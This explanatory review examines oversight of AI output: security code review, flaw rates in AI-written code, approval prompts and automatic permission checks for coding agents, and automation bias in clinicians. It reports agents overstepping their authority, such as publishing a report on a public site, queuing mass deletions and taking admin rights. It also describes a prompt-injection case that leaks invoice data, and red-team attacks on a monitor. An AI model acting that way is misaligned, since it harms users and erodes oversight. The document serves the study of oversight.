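Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested reviewers on a flaw of this kind. They asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without telling them the study was about security. For 66 participants, the code accepted negative numbers, and for the other 80, it contained a textbook SQL injection, like the one in the website with the unsafe search box. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which showed whether participants were paying attention.

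Of the 66 reviewers whose code contained the negative-number flaw, 56% found the ordinary bug but only 21% found the vulnerability. In the other group, 65% found the SQL injection. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user typed and have much the same remedy, but developers have seen SQL injection before. This suggests that many reviewers recognise familiar flaws rather than working out what an attacker could do.

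The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. This raised the total detection rates to 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the negative-number flaw. Some people who still missed the negative-number flaw had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

In a second experiment, reviewers received the instruction before the review instead of after it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a 160-line code change that let users register for a website. The change had two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

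| Instructions to reviewers | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The one-sentence instruction raised the share of flaws that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, a very large increase of roughly 4.5-fold. Braz and colleagues say it made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds rather than probabilities.

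The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though both covered the two flaws. Reviewers who missed the outdated algorithm after being told to look for security problems mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The only person who found the logged passwords without prompting worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake.

Both experiments used volunteers who had never seen the program and had no stake in the result. Real reviewers know their own product better, but they also have deadlines. It is also unclear whether the instruction would still work on a reviewer's five-hundredth change, since urging people to be attentive did not help Mackworth's radar watchers.

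Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded code review reduces security bugs, and another that found only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned potential security flaws. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), the security foundation OWASP considers security-focused review probably the best single technique for finding security bugs early, while other researchers object that it can take several reviewers to find one vulnerability.

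The experiments suggest how many. If each reviewer finds a flaw with probability p and their misses are unrelated, the number needed for a 90% chance of finding it is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p).

That means ten reviewers at 21% and four at 46%. Both numbers are optimistic, because a flaw that one developer has never heard of is probably unfamiliar to the others too.

### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

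Estimates range from about one file in eight to about half of all programs, largely because researchers measure different things.

| AI system | What researchers examined | Share with a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot, 2021 | 1,689 programs for tasks chosen because they invite dangerous mistakes | About 40% |
| Several models, 2025 (the BaxBench test) | The working parts of websites that run on the server | About half |
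| Several AI coding tools | 7,703 files in public projects whose authors credited AI | 12.1% |

The first two results appear in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) and the third in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The 12.1% figure is lower partly because many ordinary files do nothing an attacker could use. It also counts only weaknesses that researchers could detect automatically, so it may be too low.

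*Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, and newer and larger models did no better than others. Programmers at the end of 2026 use newer models than any of these, so the figures are a poor guide to the current rate.

These tests also don't show that AI writes worse code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that they typically have no matching code from human programmers. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Those models are also old now.

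For a team deciding how much to review, the total number of security flaws matters more than how the model's flaw rate compares with a person's. A model that introduces half as many flaws per change as a person, but writes four times as many changes, gives reviewers twice as many flaws to find.

### How much of it people read

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 changes written by AI agents and merged into projects of some significance between 7 May and 5 June 2026. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them before they were merged.

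| Agent | Reviewed by another person | Median time to merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

The differences between agents may be a poor measure of how careful their users are, because the person who requested a change can count as its reviewer if the agent submits it under its own name, but not if the agent uses that person's account. The sample also covers only public projects, and companies may review private code more strictly. Still, half of the Codex changes were merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time to consider what input an attacker might enter.

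Figures like these can't show how closely anyone read the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 experienced developers about this in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put a lot of effort into restricting what the agent could do, drafting plans with it and splitting large tasks into small ones before it started. They rarely watched it work. They did most of their checking afterwards, and had several ways to avoid reading everything. Some judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed the agent's summary and function names. When they didn't know a programming library or language, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier,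 after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

Relying on tests is reasonable for finding malfunctions, but tests usually check only the inputs that somebody thought of. The holiday program passes all such tests. Relying on a plan is no better, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still fail to reject negative numbers.

Several developers found the agent's code slow to understand because they hadn't written it. When asked to fix one thing, the agent might also change others, so the developer had to review everything again. Developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

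Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, and most of these users gave their agents fairly small tasks. Passi is also one of the critics of human review, but the study's results fit an experiment described in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. In that experiment, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

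### How much a team can check

Reading time limits what even good reviewers can do. The number of changes a team can read closely each day is

reviewers × minutes each / (minutes per reading × readings per change).

Suppose five developers each spend an hour a day on review, and each change needs one 30-minute close reading for security. The team can then check 10 changes a day. Suppose also that its agents produce 40 changes a day and that one in ten contains a vulnerability, spread evenly. These numbers are hypothetical, and a team can substitute its own.

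Four vulnerabilities arrive each day, and one of them is in the 10 changes that the team reads. If reviewers looking for security problems find about half of the vulnerabilities in the changes they read, as in the 2022 experiment, they stop about one of the eight that arrive every two days. Even if they found every vulnerability in those changes, they would stop only a quarter of the total.

The team could instead spend seven and a half minutes on each of the 40 changes. If that lowered the catch rate to 12%, the rate for reviewers who had no security instructions, the team would again stop about one vulnerability every two days. If half of the changes needed a second full reading after corrections, the team could closely read fewer than seven changes a day.

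Reviewers can use the hour better by choosing which changes to read. If 10 of the 40 deal with passwords, payments or database commands and contain three of the four vulnerabilities, reading those 10 stops three vulnerabilities every two days without anyone having to work faster.

### Scanners, AI reviewers and proofs

Software can check all 40 changes, but the available methods establish different things.

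| Method | What a clean result establishes | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | A person who may know the product noticed nothing wrong | Unfamiliar flaws, and flaws in code that nobody read closely |
| Automatic scanner | The scanner found none of the patterns or crashes it can detect | Flaws that depend on what the program is meant to do |
| AI reviewer | The model recognised no flaw | Flaws the model overlooks |
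| Machine-checked proof | The program has a stated property for every input the proof covers | Flaws unrelated to that property, and errors in the proof's assumptions |

A scanner can easily find an outdated password algorithm, because the algorithm's name is in the code. The flaw in the holiday program is much harder to find, because the program doesn't crash and only someone who knows how holiday works can say that the balance shouldn't rise after a request. Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

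AI reviewers also do well on more familiar flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that Z3, a logic-solving program, had proved vulnerable, and asked the model that had written each piece to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 flaws, or 79%. Like the human reviewers in the 2022 experiment, they evidently had security knowledge that they didn't apply until asked.

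That result doesn't show that AI review is better than human review, because the flaws were different. It also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because every sample was vulnerable. Each model was checking for its own mistakes, which are probably the hardest for it to detect, so a team that uses one model to write code may do better using another to review it.

A proof offers a much stronger guarantee. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. *Prediction*, an essay by the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), argues that this suits language models well because the checker will reject any invalid proof they produce. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review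 it.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. The team turned 239 of the existing tests into specifications. Claude then proved that each compiled test program would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

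No feasible amount of testing could show that a program handles every eight-byte input securely. There are 2⁶⁴ such inputs, and a computer that tried a million a second would need almost 585,000 years to test them all.

The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that writing them exposed hundreds of bugs the earlier tests had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files, that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. Claude patched bugs as it found them.

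The guarantee covers only the test programs, running one task at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and incorrect hardware behavior among the remaining risks. EconoTimes adds that the libraries may contain other bugs.

More fundamentally, somebody still has to decide what to prove. A proof that the holiday program never crashes could be correct even if the program let employees award themselves extra days. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, argue that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries about who will check specifications and models now that AI produces so many, and wants people to stop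 calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties they proved.

Human review is therefore still needed, but it could become much more manageable. The rule that a request must never increase an employee's holiday can be written in one line, and a person has to think of it only once. A proof checker can then enforce it on every later change, including the 30 a day that nobody has time to read.

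## Whether approval prompts stop harmful actions by AI agents

People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time may let most dangerous commands through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people stopped 14% of dangerous commands and an automatic check stopped 89%. Anthropic sells both the agent and the check. Independent studies suggest that people do better when the approval prompt includes the facts needed to judge the action, and that automatic checks do much worse when the user's instructions are vague.

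### What a prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's Codex can act freely within a restricted area called a sandbox, and prompts the user before acting outside it, for example to edit other files or use a blocked network connection.

Approval prompts usually show a command, which may give little indication of its effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. They studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them do so, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31.

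Users may also need facts that aren't in the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, adapts some examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared group of computers, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The user can't judge whether to approve the deletion without knowing whose job it is. In another, a user asks the agent to remove old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it tries to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

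In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. People often can't tell either of these from the command alone.

Sometimes an approval prompt omits a fact from several steps earlier that the user needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so to see a reason to refuse, the user has to remember the restriction and know what went into the file.

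Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts help. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with 20 volunteers using each kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
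| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the fullest prompts refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but they were also better at telling the two apart. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for those who saw the short description. Most of the improvement came from including the facts in the prompt, and the further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance.

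People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the rearranged facts. Someone trying to finish their own work may not spend that long on approvals.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it, because most of the requested actions are probably safe.

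Imagine 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 3% of prompts at random, and that user will probably let all 10 dangerous commands through or stop just one. If d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, then

approval rate = 1 − [d × catch rate + (1 − d) × false alarm rate].

When d is 1%, the difference between catching every dangerous command and catching none moves the approval rate by only one percentage point.

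An automatic check can approve requests as readily as a tired human reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the check OpenAI built for Codex, in which a second AI agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the check approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%.

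Users' settings are better evidence that prompts annoy people enough to weaken the safeguard. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Some of those users may have been working where an agent could do little damage, but Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports.

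### Anthropic's experiment

To measure whether people read approval prompts, a study must include one they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic check, on the same commands.

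The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it only about 5% of the time, while the check's rate stayed about the same throughout.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but testers who saw the dangerous command later may also have learned to expect safe ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

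The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone whose own data was at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Even people with something to lose don't always pay attention. Alexey Grigorev, for example, let an agent run the command that deleted his own website.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. It also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If the testers saw variations on only 20 commands, the check's 89% would be based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

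The experiment's largest gap is the lack of a false alarm rate for either side. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have matched the group's catch rate without being able to recognise danger.

Two independent experiments did measure refusals of legitimate requests, and people caught much more in both. One was by Hossain and colleagues. In the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping.

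| Experiment | People approving each action | Requests they should have refused | Caught | Legitimate requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

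Both of the smaller experiments were short, and participants only had to judge requests. Bad requests were also common, which makes them easier to notice. Anthropic's testers encountered one bad request during a coding session, which is closer to a programmer's normal work. The three experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but they suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on what people can catch.

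### What a person adds to the check

Human approval could still be worth keeping if people caught the commands that the check missed. Anthropic reported that people blocked 6 commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that people approved.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
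| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either one could block a command, the pair would stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person would block only 6 more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have to answer every prompt.

People blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If people and software made unrelated mistakes, people would have blocked 13.6% of those commands, or about 16, so an estimate based on that assumption would overstate the benefit. Some commands are probably hard for both, perhaps because they resemble routine work or because the danger depends on a fact that neither has.

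The 89.6% is also calculated from separate decisions. Someone who knows that software has already screened a command may check it less carefully, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when their AI flagged nothing.

A more promising approach would let software approve routine actions and send only doubtful ones to a person. Yan tested a version of this with a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused all 18 actions, while another saw only the 10 that an AI model had picked out, which included all 7 that overstepped.

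The second group had the model's help but approved 46% of the actions that overstepped, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, postponing most of their decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about.

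People may have done better than Yan's results suggest, because some of the extra actions were harmless or even helpful. In each group, more than 80% of the participants who had to decide whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight allowed the call. The reduction from 18 prompts to 10 was also modest for an 11-minute session. A programmer whose prompts fell from 200 a day to 5 might give each one much more attention, but Yan's experiment doesn't show this.

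### Where automatic checks go wrong

Anthropic reported in March that an earlier version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

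In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user may ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic collected some of the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop real mistakes. But because the collection partly consists of these refusals, it can't be used to estimate how often people stop such mistakes.

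Misunderstanding what the user had permitted was a far bigger problem in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' automatic checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the user's authority and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. Claude Code's checks approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, much worse than in Anthropic's own tests.

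The main reason is that the requests were vague. A user might ask an agent to delete old files from certain projects without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues switched to a stronger Claude model, misses almost disappeared, but only because that model refused to give a verdict on many actions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

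This is the best argument for asking the user, who may be the only one who knows whose files they meant. But the user can also state the limit at the start. When Yang and colleagues added the limit to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the checks now approved 8% to 26% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Real users won't always think of the right limit, and the limits in these tests contained the exact rules the researchers used for marking. Even so, writing one sentence before the work starts takes much less attention than judging every deletion.

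Attackers can get past automatic checks too. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### What happened in real use

Anthropic also compared human approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the model found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database.

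The gap is consistent with the experiment, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work where mistakes are serious. Cautious users may also prefer manual approval, which would bias the comparison the other way.

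The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged a hypothetical 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Comparing the overall risk would require the real flagging rates.

Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

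- An agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of graphics processors.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

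These incidents show that agents propose seriously harmful actions in ordinary work and that an automatic check can stop some of them. Anthropic doesn't provide a similar list of harmful actions that the check missed. We also can't tell whether the employees would have refused these three actions if the agent had asked for approval.

### Approving plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that people most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Users also see a plan before the work starts and can edit it.

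The difference doesn't have to mean that people read plans more carefully. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a plan had 16 separate choices and the user objected to each with a probability of 3%, the chance of at least one objection would be

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

Many objections may also have nothing to do with safety, such as a preference for a different programming library. To measure how often people catch dangerous steps in plans, researchers would have to plant such steps, as Anthropic did with single commands.

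Approving a plan doesn't cover what an agent does if the plan fails. The plan to upload a report to an internal drive was fine, but the danger arose only when the upload failed and the agent looked for another way to share the report. Even after a user approves a plan, something still needs to check the agent's later actions.

### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. In its March account, it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it kept the recommendation in its August announcement.

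This advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The likeliest defence is that an engineer checking a few changes to a system they know, with their own company's data at risk, is more attentive than a paid tester on the fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how much such an engineer catches, and much the same advantages weren't enough for Grigorev.

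Making actions reversible reduces the need to get every approval right. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking about each command. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the system held the changes so the user could reject them. The user still has to approve an agent's access to sensitive files, because leaking a password can't be undone. The system protects only files on the user's own machine, so it wouldn't have saved Grigorev's website, which was in the cloud.

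## What helps reviewers catch more errors

Reviewers do better when something flags the specific outputs that are likely to be wrong, and when they later learn the right answer. Having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer, a common recommendation, has produced mixed results. It didn't help in an experiment where doctors used an AI that gradually stopped working.

### Answering before the AI does

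Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's is meant to reduce anchoring, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing because it makes people think when they might otherwise go along with the AI. Other versions delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that people relied less on wrong AI advice with cognitive forcing than with explanations. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop them.

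Columbia University described a finding that people defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. It comes from experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In these experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors named skin conditions from photographs. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about roughly two of them. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential lay people was 8 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who also saw a language model's explanation, the share rose by 19 points.

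However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group. The measure of deference is also crude, since someone could get two images wrong simply because the images were hard.

### An AI for heart sounds that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a tougher test, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's classification before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

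The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in earlier testing. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even in the first block they did worse than the AI, which scored 90%. In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Each group had only 24 physicians and their scores varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. The gap therefore doesn't establish that answering first does harm, but there is no sign of the benefit the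 researchers had predicted.

The physicians' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the physicians could still tell a normal heartbeat from an abnormal one. They went wrong when they saw the AI's answer and abandoned some of their correct ones. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so it contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every mistaken one.

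The physicians also became less sure of their first answers as the AI got worse, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

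A real malfunction might be slower or more erratic, which could make it harder to notice. But a doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, while these physicians could only replay the recording.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A reviewer who follows the AI less often isn't necessarily right more often. The studies also make different comparisons. *To Trust or to Think* compared cognitive forcing with explanations, which can make people rely on an AI more, while Schlicker and colleagues compared two groups who saw the AI's answer without an explanation at different times.

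The most likely explanation, though, is that only some reviewers had a way to check who was right when they disagreed with the AI. The call workers in Pennsylvania could open a family's records. A physician who hears a murmur that the AI doesn't report has nothing else to consult, and has just been told that the AI is 96% accurate. None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying the evidence available to reviewers.

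Seeing the AI's answer first may even help when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with ordinary medical resources. The 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so deferring to it usually helped.

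The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer can therefore get a more independent second opinion by keeping their own answer from the AI until it has given one.

First answers are also useful as records. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of heart sounds and an AI about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of recordings (18% where only the physician is wrong and 8% where only the AI is). If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree on half. A hospital that logged first answers could see that jump even if none of its physicians noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to spot a malfunction, though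 they didn't test such a log.

### Looking for reasons to agree

A reviewer who is unsure can investigate, but people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and give it too much weight, which is known as confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded their own estimates before seeing any AI output. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

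In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They got 73% to 74% of the questions right, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting every AI answer. Ten people who did the research without AI averaged 73%.

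A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and Recchia and colleagues think people grew more confident whenever they confirmed one of them. Or websites may have misled people on the same questions that had misled the AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people who knew the AI's answer with people who didn't on the questions it got wrong, and ten people are too few for that.

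The researchers also gave half of the freelancers a GPT-4-written list of things to look up, but it didn't help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Showing reviewers arguments for both sides looks more promising. In the other experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and half of them first read an AI-written case for each possible answer. Those who did weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so someone needs to repeat it. If the result holds up, the remedy would be easy to adopt, because software can write the case against its own answer.

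### Warnings and nudges

General warnings that an AI can be wrong seem to do little. The freelancers were warned, and so were the recruiters in Italy and Germany who followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one. Telling reviewers what to look for can work much better, as it did when the code reviewers were told to look for security problems.

A nudge can be even more specific and point to a particular answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 72 physicians. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, the physicians had at least 10 hours of instruction in using language models. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

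One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating for each recommendation and a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged accuracy scores from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

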